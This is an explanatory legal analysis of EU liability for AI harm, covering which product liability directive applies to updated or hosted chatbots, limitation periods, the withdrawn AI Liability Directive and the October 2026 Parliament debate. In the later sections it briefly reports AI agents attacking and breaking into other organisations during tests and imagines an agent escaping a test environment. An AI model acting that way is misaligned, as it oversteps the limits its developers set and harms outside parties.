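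The EU corrected the wording on 7 May 2026. The German version of the correction, *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026), replaces "after 9 December" with "after 8 December". Germany's bill had already avoided the gap by keeping the old German act for products placed on the market up to and including 8 December.

### A November model with a January update

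Suppose a laboratory releases a chatbot to the European public on 16 November 2026 and updates its model on 18 January 2027. On 8 March, the chatbot tells a parent to give ten times the right dose of cough syrup. Which directive applies depends on when the product reached the market, not on the date of the poisoning, so the 1985 Directive applies unless the January update created a new product.

Which directive applies could decide the case. Under the 1985 Directive, the parent must first persuade the court that software is a product at all, and cannot rely on the new directive's right to disclosure (Article 9) or its presumptions (Article 10). An update does not bring a product released in November under the new law merely because the laboratory still controls the product. Control affects the date for judging a defect, but not the date the product first reached the market.

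The German government states in its notes that updates to software from before 9 December 2026 are irrelevant unless they substantially modify it. Under the directive's general test, an update does this only if it makes an unforeseen change to the product and creates a new, different or greater danger. The table applies this test to four possible January updates.

| January update | Directive likely to apply in March | Reason |
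|---|---|---|
| Closes a security hole | 1985 | The risk falls |
| Makes the same answers appear faster | 1985 | Performance changes, but the danger does not |
| Lets the chatbot recommend children's doses, which it used to refuse | 2024 | The update adds a danger, unless the original assessment foresaw it |
| Replaces the model with a newly trained one | Probably 2024 | The new model is arguably a new product in its own right |

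In the third case, the laboratory could cite a sentence in its November risk assessment saying that later versions may give more medical advice. That should not be enough, because a company that expects to release updates may not have considered the risk of confusing millilitres with teaspoons. A court should ask whether the assessment dealt with the particular change.

The laboratory might also argue that only an outsider can create a new product by modifying an old one, because the German bill's main rule on modifications applies to people who act without the maker's consent. Recital 40 is a good answer because it expressly includes software updates. According to the German notes, the expiry period for claims also restarts when an update substantially modifies a product.

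A small update could leave the parent worse off than a large one. If the January change was minor but introduced the error about doses, the 1985 Directive would still apply. It excuses a producer if the defect probably did not exist when the product entered circulation, which in this case was November. The parent could argue that the update is separate software that reached the market in January, but this argument is uncertain because the German notes treat an update as a change to an existing product.

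To prove that the 2024 Directive applies, the parent may also need the laboratory's version history, which could show that the January update was substantial. But Article 9 gives the parent a right to demand that history only if the Directive applies. German courts can instead use their general power to order a party to produce documents. Elsewhere, a judge might have to assume provisionally that the new law applies before ordering disclosure.

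### When an online service reaches the market

Article 4(8) defines placing on the market as the first time a product becomes available on the EU market. A product becomes available through any supply for distribution, consumption or use in the course of business. A launch outside the EU does not count. If the laboratory had opened its chatbot to Americans in November but to Europeans only in January, the 2024 Directive would apply without any argument about updates.

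For physical goods, EU product law applies to each individual item rather than to the design. A kettle that first goes on sale on 10 December falls under the 2024 Directive even if the factory has sold identical kettles since 2020. The same approach works for a program that customers download, since each customer receives a copy. But a user of a hosted chatbot receives only access to a program on the laboratory's computers.

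A laboratory can argue that its chatbot is a single program, first made available in November, and that everyone who uses it later is using that same product. A parent who opened an account in February can reply that the laboratory supplied the chatbot for that parent's use in February. On the parent's reading, two people who receive the same wrong answer on the same day may have claims under different directives. The same can happen with two identical kettles if one was placed on the market before the start date and the other after it.

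The AI Act gives the parent's argument some support. When legislators wanted to let companies keep selling high-risk systems of an existing type, they wrote a special rule in that Act, and the 2024 Directive has no such rule. The laboratory's reading still fits the word "first" more easily when nobody receives a separate copy, and only the Court of Justice can decide between the two readings. The dispute should matter less as laboratories replace the models launched before December 2026.

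The position is clearer if a pharmacy chain launches its own chatbot in January using the laboratory's November model. The chatbot is a new product, so the 2024 Directive applies to the chain. The laboratory may argue that its model is still an old product, but its liability for a component depends on a defect in the finished product, which here is new. This favours applying the 2024 Directive to both companies. Otherwise, the parent would have to sue them under different laws for the same wrong dose.

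### Three, ten and 25 years

Article 16 keeps the 1985 Directive's three-year period for suing. The period cannot start until the injured person knows, or should know, which company is liable, so it can end at different times for different defendants. A parent might learn in March 2027 that the pharmacy chain's chatbot gave the wrong dose, but not discover until 2028 which laboratory supplied the model. The parent could then sue the laboratory after the deadline for suing the pharmacy chain had passed, provided they could not reasonably have found out sooner.

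Article 17 also keeps the general ten-year limit, which applies regardless of what the victim knows, unless they have started proceedings by then. Ordinary updates do not restart it. The dispute over hosted services matters here too, because if a chatbot counts as a single product and stays substantially the same, someone who first uses it in its tenth year may have only months to sue.

It is also unclear what counts as starting proceedings. The Commission's draft required a case before a national court, but the final text does not mention a court. The Bundesrat wanted the German act to specify which steps would be enough. The Bundesregierung refused, because the term comes from EU law and a national definition could not restrict it. Formal proceedings outside court may be enough, but a cautious claimant will file a lawsuit.

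The limit rises to 25 years if the victim could not sue within ten because the injury was slow to appear. Suppose a homeowner photographs some old roof panels in 2029 and a chatbot wrongly says that they contain no asbestos. He saws them up, and in 2050 a doctor finds a cancer caused by the dust. If the chatbot reached the market in January 2027, he can sue until January 2052, provided he also meets the three-year limit. If it reached the market in November 2026 and nobody substantially modified it, the 1985 Directive applies and his right to sue expired in November 2036.

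## The withdrawn AI Liability Directive and the call for a new law, 2022 to 2026

People whose losses fall outside the 2024 Directive usually have to prove that somebody was careless. In September 2022, alongside its draft of that directive, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to make this easier in cases involving AI. It would have covered fault-based claims by any victim, including a company, for any loss that national law compensates. The Commission withdrew it in October 2025. A year later, after AI agents had attacked other organisations during tests, members of the European Parliament were asking for a new liability law.

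### What the proposal would have added

In a fault-based claim over an AI system, the claimant must show that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness affected the system's output, and that the output caused the damage. The link between carelessness and output is often the hardest to prove, because the claimant can rarely tell whether the system would have produced the same output if the defendant had been careful.

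Article 4 of the proposal dealt only with the link between the defendant's breach of duty and the AI system's output. The claimant had to show that the defendant had breached a duty directly intended to prevent the damage that occurred, and that the breach was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The court would then presume that the breach had influenced the output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. If the defendant was the provider of a high-risk AI system, the breach had to concern one of the AI Act requirements on a fixed list, such as good training data, human oversight or accuracy. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

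Article 3 would have given claimants access to evidence about high-risk systems, and in some ways it went further than the disclosure rules in the 2024 Directive. A victim could seek a court order for evidence before suing if the company had already refused to provide it. Claimants could also obtain records from a company they were not suing if they had made all proportionate attempts to get them from the defendant. Courts could order companies to preserve evidence, such as logs they would otherwise delete. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would presume the breach that the evidence was meant to prove, and that presumed breach could support the presumption in Article 4.

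Most general chatbots are not high-risk, so their victims could not have used Article 3 at all.

### A rejected loan application

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring system rejects a recent immigrant because its training data included very few people like her. She borrows from another lender and pays €6,000 more in interest. She cannot claim compensation under the 2024 Directive, which covers neither discrimination nor pure economic loss.

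The AI Liability Directive might have helped her. The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use, so she could have asked the bank and the system's provider for records of how the system was trained and tested. If the records showed that the training data fell short of the AI Act's standards, the court would have presumed that the poor data led to her rejection. She would still have had to prove that the rejection cost her €6,000, and national law would have had to allow compensation for that kind of loss. French law in principle compensates any loss caused by someone's fault. German negligence law generally does not cover purely financial losses unless the defendant broke a rule meant to protect the victim against them.

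Her position would have been worse if a bank employee had read the score and then rejected her. According to recital 15 of the proposal, the directive did not need to cover damage from a human decision when the AI system "only provided information or advice". The Commission reasoned that the victim can then trace the damage to a person's act, as in a case without AI. That reasoning is weak if the employee simply follows a score that nobody at the bank can explain.

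Recital 15 is the most important part of the proposed AI Liability Directive for chatbots. The parent who asks about cough syrup and the hiker who asks about a mushroom both act on a chatbot's advice. They could lose a product liability claim because a court may treat the answer as information, and the directive would probably have excluded their claims for a similar reason. Reviving the 2022 text would therefore not resolve the main dispute over chatbots' answers.

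| Case | 2024 Directive | AI Liability Directive as proposed |
|---|---|---|
| A bank's system automatically rejects a loan | Does not apply | Disclosure and the presumption |
| A bank employee reads the score and rejects the loan | Does not apply | Probably no help |
| A parent follows a chatbot's wrong advice on a dose | Disputed | Probably no help |
| An agent on the market deletes a company's files | Does not apply | The presumption, if proof is excessively difficult |
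| A hospital runs an automatic triage system against its instructions, and a child waits too long | Applies to the maker, if the system is defective | Disclosure and the presumption, also against the hospital |

### Doubts in Parliament

Wagner welcomed the reform of product liability in 2022 but questioned whether the EU needed a second directive at that stage. A provider under the AI Act is essentially a manufacturer under product liability law, so both proposals mainly targeted the same companies, with similar rules on evidence. Wagner also found it odd that the fixed list of duties applied only to providers of high-risk systems, where a court might most need to recognise further duties. The objection to a second directive is persuasive for physical injuries, because those victims can claim under the 2024 Directive without proving fault, but it is weaker for the loan applicant, whose loss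 that directive does not cover.

Parliament and the Council made little progress on the proposal. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, an official timeline, records that discussions stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act, and that the Commission sent an updated text in July 2024. That September, a study by Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and other "high-impact" systems, which would have made it far more useful to people harmed by chatbots. The study also recommended turning it into a regulation on liability for software in general. Stieffatre's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* reports a further recommendation, that the Commission take account of Parliament's 2020 call for strict liability for operators of high-risk systems.

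Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes a debate in which a Liberal member called the proposal "profoundly unnecessary". Many of the people she had consulted had told her they knew of no case that existing law did not cover. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member in charge of the file, replied that companies faced 27 different liability laws. The proposal would have harmonised these laws only slightly, because it left the definitions of fault and damage and the standard of proof to national law, and allowed member states to adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

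### The withdrawal

In its February 2025 work programme, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". Euronews (2025) reported that the Commission had promised to assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Voss predicted a "Wild West approach" that would benefit only large technology companies.

In April, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, gave a parliamentary committee further reasons for the withdrawal. According to Euronews (2025), she wanted the EU to implement the AI Act fully before proposing new rules, and she preferred regulations to directives because member states implement directives in different ways. Her second reason supports replacing the directive with a regulation rather than having no law. *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU’s AI strategy* (2025), published by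 the think tank CEPS, had already made the case for a regulation and argued that the withdrawal would leave victims with less protection and businesses with less legal certainty.

Parliament was divided. In May its Internal Market Committee called the directive "premature and unnecessary" and asked the Legal Affairs Committee to propose rejecting it. Lagodinsky, a German Green, disagreed in *Abandoning the AI Liability Directive brings unacceptable risks* (2025). He supported cutting red tape but thought that dropping this law would harm innovation and investment.

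In a study that Parliament published in July 2025, law professor Andrea Bertolini found existing rules inadequate for the complexity and autonomy of modern AI, according to CADE Project's *EU study calls for overhaul of AI liability rules*. He expected the withdrawal to fragment the law but considered the original proposal even worse than no legislation, as MLex's *Strict liability for AI damages called for by EU Parliament study* (2025) reports. The study recommends a separate strict liability law for high-risk systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high risk AI systems*. Under such a law, the loan applicant would not have to prove that anybody was careless, but most general chatbots would not be covered.

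The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025. On 3 December the Legal Affairs Committee decided against challenging it in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*.

### The debate of October 2026

The agent incidents of 2026 changed the argument for a new law. Supporters had mostly talked about individuals who could not prove why an AI system had harmed them, but the victims now included organisations, and the harm came from tests of models before any sale. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI governance, said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of Parliament thought the law did not fully protect the public or European businesses when AI companies' experiments caused harm. Virkkunen maintained that the AI Act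 was enough.

The full Parliament debated the issue on 22 October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a liability act that also covered AI testing and development. She said that when a phone charger explodes in a house, nobody calls it innovative and its manufacturer has to pay.

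The 2024 Directive already applies that principle to AI systems on the market. The comparison also weakens her case on testing, because if a charger explodes in its maker's laboratory and burns down the house next door, the neighbour normally has no product liability claim and must rely on negligence or a special national rule. Her proposal would therefore treat AI developers more strictly than charger makers. A good reason to do so is that an agent that escapes from a test can damage computers anywhere in the world, whereas a charger endangers only people nearby.

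Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who helped lead Parliament's work on the 2026 changes to the AI Act, replied that the act already gave Europe a full set of rules and that the Socialists and Greens seemed to be living on another planet. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) summarises an earlier interview in which Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, answered this argument by pointing out that fines can punish a company without compensating its victims. Kokalari's own political group was not united. Voss, who belonged to the same group, proposed an international inspection system for AI, modelled on the one for nuclear energy, with liability requirements and compulsory testing before release.

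Speaking for the Commission, Jozef Síkela said it had supported the AI Liability Directive but had met "a big reluctance" in the Council. He added that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. His account suggests that national governments, as well as the Commission, would have to change their minds before a new law could pass.

### Proposals after the incidents

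Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. He did so after OpenAI's agents had broken into another company. A law limited to such models could help an organisation hacked by an agent, but it would not help a poisoned child or a rejected borrower.

Improve the News' *Letter Demands New EU AI Liability Rules After Directive Cut* covers an appeal by civil society groups for new liability legislation. An open letter from The Future Society and other organisations in November 2026 focused instead on enforcing the AI Act. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the letter asked the EU to use all its powers, up to removing models from the market, and to build the capacity to check what companies report about themselves. Such enforcement might prevent some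 accidents, but it would not compensate anyone who is injured.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not proposed a replacement for the AI Liability Directive. On 10 November, *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), by Parliament's liberal group Renew Europe, still treated the promised assessment as pending. The group wanted the assessment to cover how easily families can obtain redress when a child is harmed. Michael McNamara, a member of the group, said that a parent may see what a chatbot told a child but will find it much harder to learn how the company designed it to respond to a lonely or distressed child. The 2024 Directive's disclosure rules can help a parent who sues get this information.

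The group was discussing the proposed EU KIDS Act, which would require providers to keep children away from chatbot features that imitate personal relationships and are likely to create emotional dependency. The proposal mainly serves to prevent harm, but it could also affect liability. If it becomes law, a court might treat this duty as a mandatory safety requirement, and a breach could then trigger the 2024 Directive's presumption of defect when a child develops a diagnosed illness. The Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. According to Pliauškaitė's *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, it is a consumer protection law on addictive design and other manipulative online practices.

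### Which gaps a new law would fill

Existing law helps the loan applicant more than the debate in Parliament suggested. EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions about people and lets them claim compensation, including for financial loss, when a company uses their data unlawfully. The company must then prove that it was not responsible. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice applied the restrictions to a credit score on which lenders rely heavily, so an employee's signature on the rejection does not necessarily defeat the claim. In this respect the applicant is better off than she would have been under recital 15 of the withdrawn proposal. If she can show facts that suggest ethnic discrimination, EU equality law also requires the lender to disprove it.

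These laws do not help someone who loses €10,000 by following a chatbot's wrong tax advice. If the user paid for a tax service, a contract claim may succeed. If the user relied on a free general chatbot, a claim depends on the terms of use and on whether national negligence law covers purely financial loss. The 2022 proposal would not have changed this, because it let each country decide which losses count and excluded most cases in which the AI only gave advice. A new law could fill the gap only by making companies liable for some kinds of financial loss, and it would need to limit that liability because a single wrong answer about a tax deadline could cost thousands of users money on the same day.

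Business victims have a stronger case for new rules on evidence. National negligence law already protects companies, so a firm can sue if an AI agent damages its servers. The firm can examine its own logs, but it cannot see what instructions the agent received or what warnings the agent's developer ignored. The 2024 Directive's disclosure rules do not apply to companies' claims, and national rules on obtaining documents differ widely.

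Harm before release is the clearest gap in strict liability, because the 2024 Directive gives developers a defence for products they have not placed on the market or put into service. The AI Liability Directive would have covered unreleased systems, but only where there was fault. If a laboratory tests an agent in an environment that outside experts have checked and approved, and the agent escapes through a flaw nobody knew about, the laboratory may not have been careless. Even a revived directive might then give the victim nothing, and making the laboratory pay would require a strict liability law. Such a law would usually cover tests abroad that cause damage in the EU, because EU rules generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs. However, a victim might struggle to enforce a judgment against a company with no assets in Europe.

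The gap is smaller for deployers, the businesses and public bodies that use AI systems in their work. A hospital that runs a triage system contrary to its instructions is already liable for negligence, and German law presumes a mistake if a risk that the hospital could fully control injures a patient. In France, whoever has charge of a physical object, such as a delivery robot, can be liable for the harm it causes even if they were not careless. Wagner expected the 2022 presumption to make little difference to deployers, because the AI Act requires them to do little more than follow the instructions and supply suitable data. A new law would add most where a deployer uses software whose supplier holds the records, as when a bank buys credit scores from another company.

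### Costs, innovation and insurance

Neither side has strong economic evidence. The Commission's proposal estimated that common rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the EU's AI market in 2025, mainly by reducing legal uncertainty for companies. The figure came from a consultants' model built in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and it assumed that member states would otherwise pass conflicting AI liability laws. In a 2020 survey, 43% of companies that planned to use AI but had not yet done so named liability as an external obstacle, more than named any other. The survey does not show whether these companies feared having to pay or were unsure what the law required, and a new law might deter the first group but reassure the second.

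Parliament's Internal Market Committee criticised the Commission for relying on hypothetical scenarios, according to BABL AI's *European Parliament Committee Opposes AI Liability Directive, Citing Innovation Risks*. The committee also feared that investors would fund lawsuits in return for a share of the compensation, and that small businesses would suffer most. BABL AI notes that only 8% of EU businesses used AI in 2023, up 0.4 percentage points in two years. No AI Liability Directive was in force then, so the figure cannot show that the directive would have reduced adoption.

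Insurance could make a stricter law affordable for companies. An aide to Voss argued in Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive* that companies would probably need insurance, but that 85% of products and services sold in the EU are already insured. Compulsory insurance would therefore not be a strange idea, though insurers might still be unable to price the risks of AI.

Some of those risks look manageable. The chatbot in the earlier example would answer 100,000 questions a day about medicine doses and cause about 180 injuries a year. The damage would come to roughly €3.6 million a year, or ten cents a question, which a company could add to its price or recover through advertising. An insurer would need a reliable error rate to calculate the premium. If the chatbot made five times as many mistakes in real use as in tests, the cost would be 50 cents a question, and an insurer that had based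 its premium on the tests would lose heavily.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, reports that major insurers are already trying out policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. Tran finds private insurance best suited to harm with identifiable victims and measurable losses. It works less well for catastrophes, such as nuclear accidents, where the state often has to act as insurer of last resort. General-purpose models could strain insurers in a similar way even when each loss is small. If 500 businesses build chatbots on the same model and a faulty update makes them all give dangerous advice, their insurers will receive the claims at the same time. A compensation fund that AI companies pay into could spread such losses, but one backed by taxpayers would be harder to justify because the public would bear a private business's risks.
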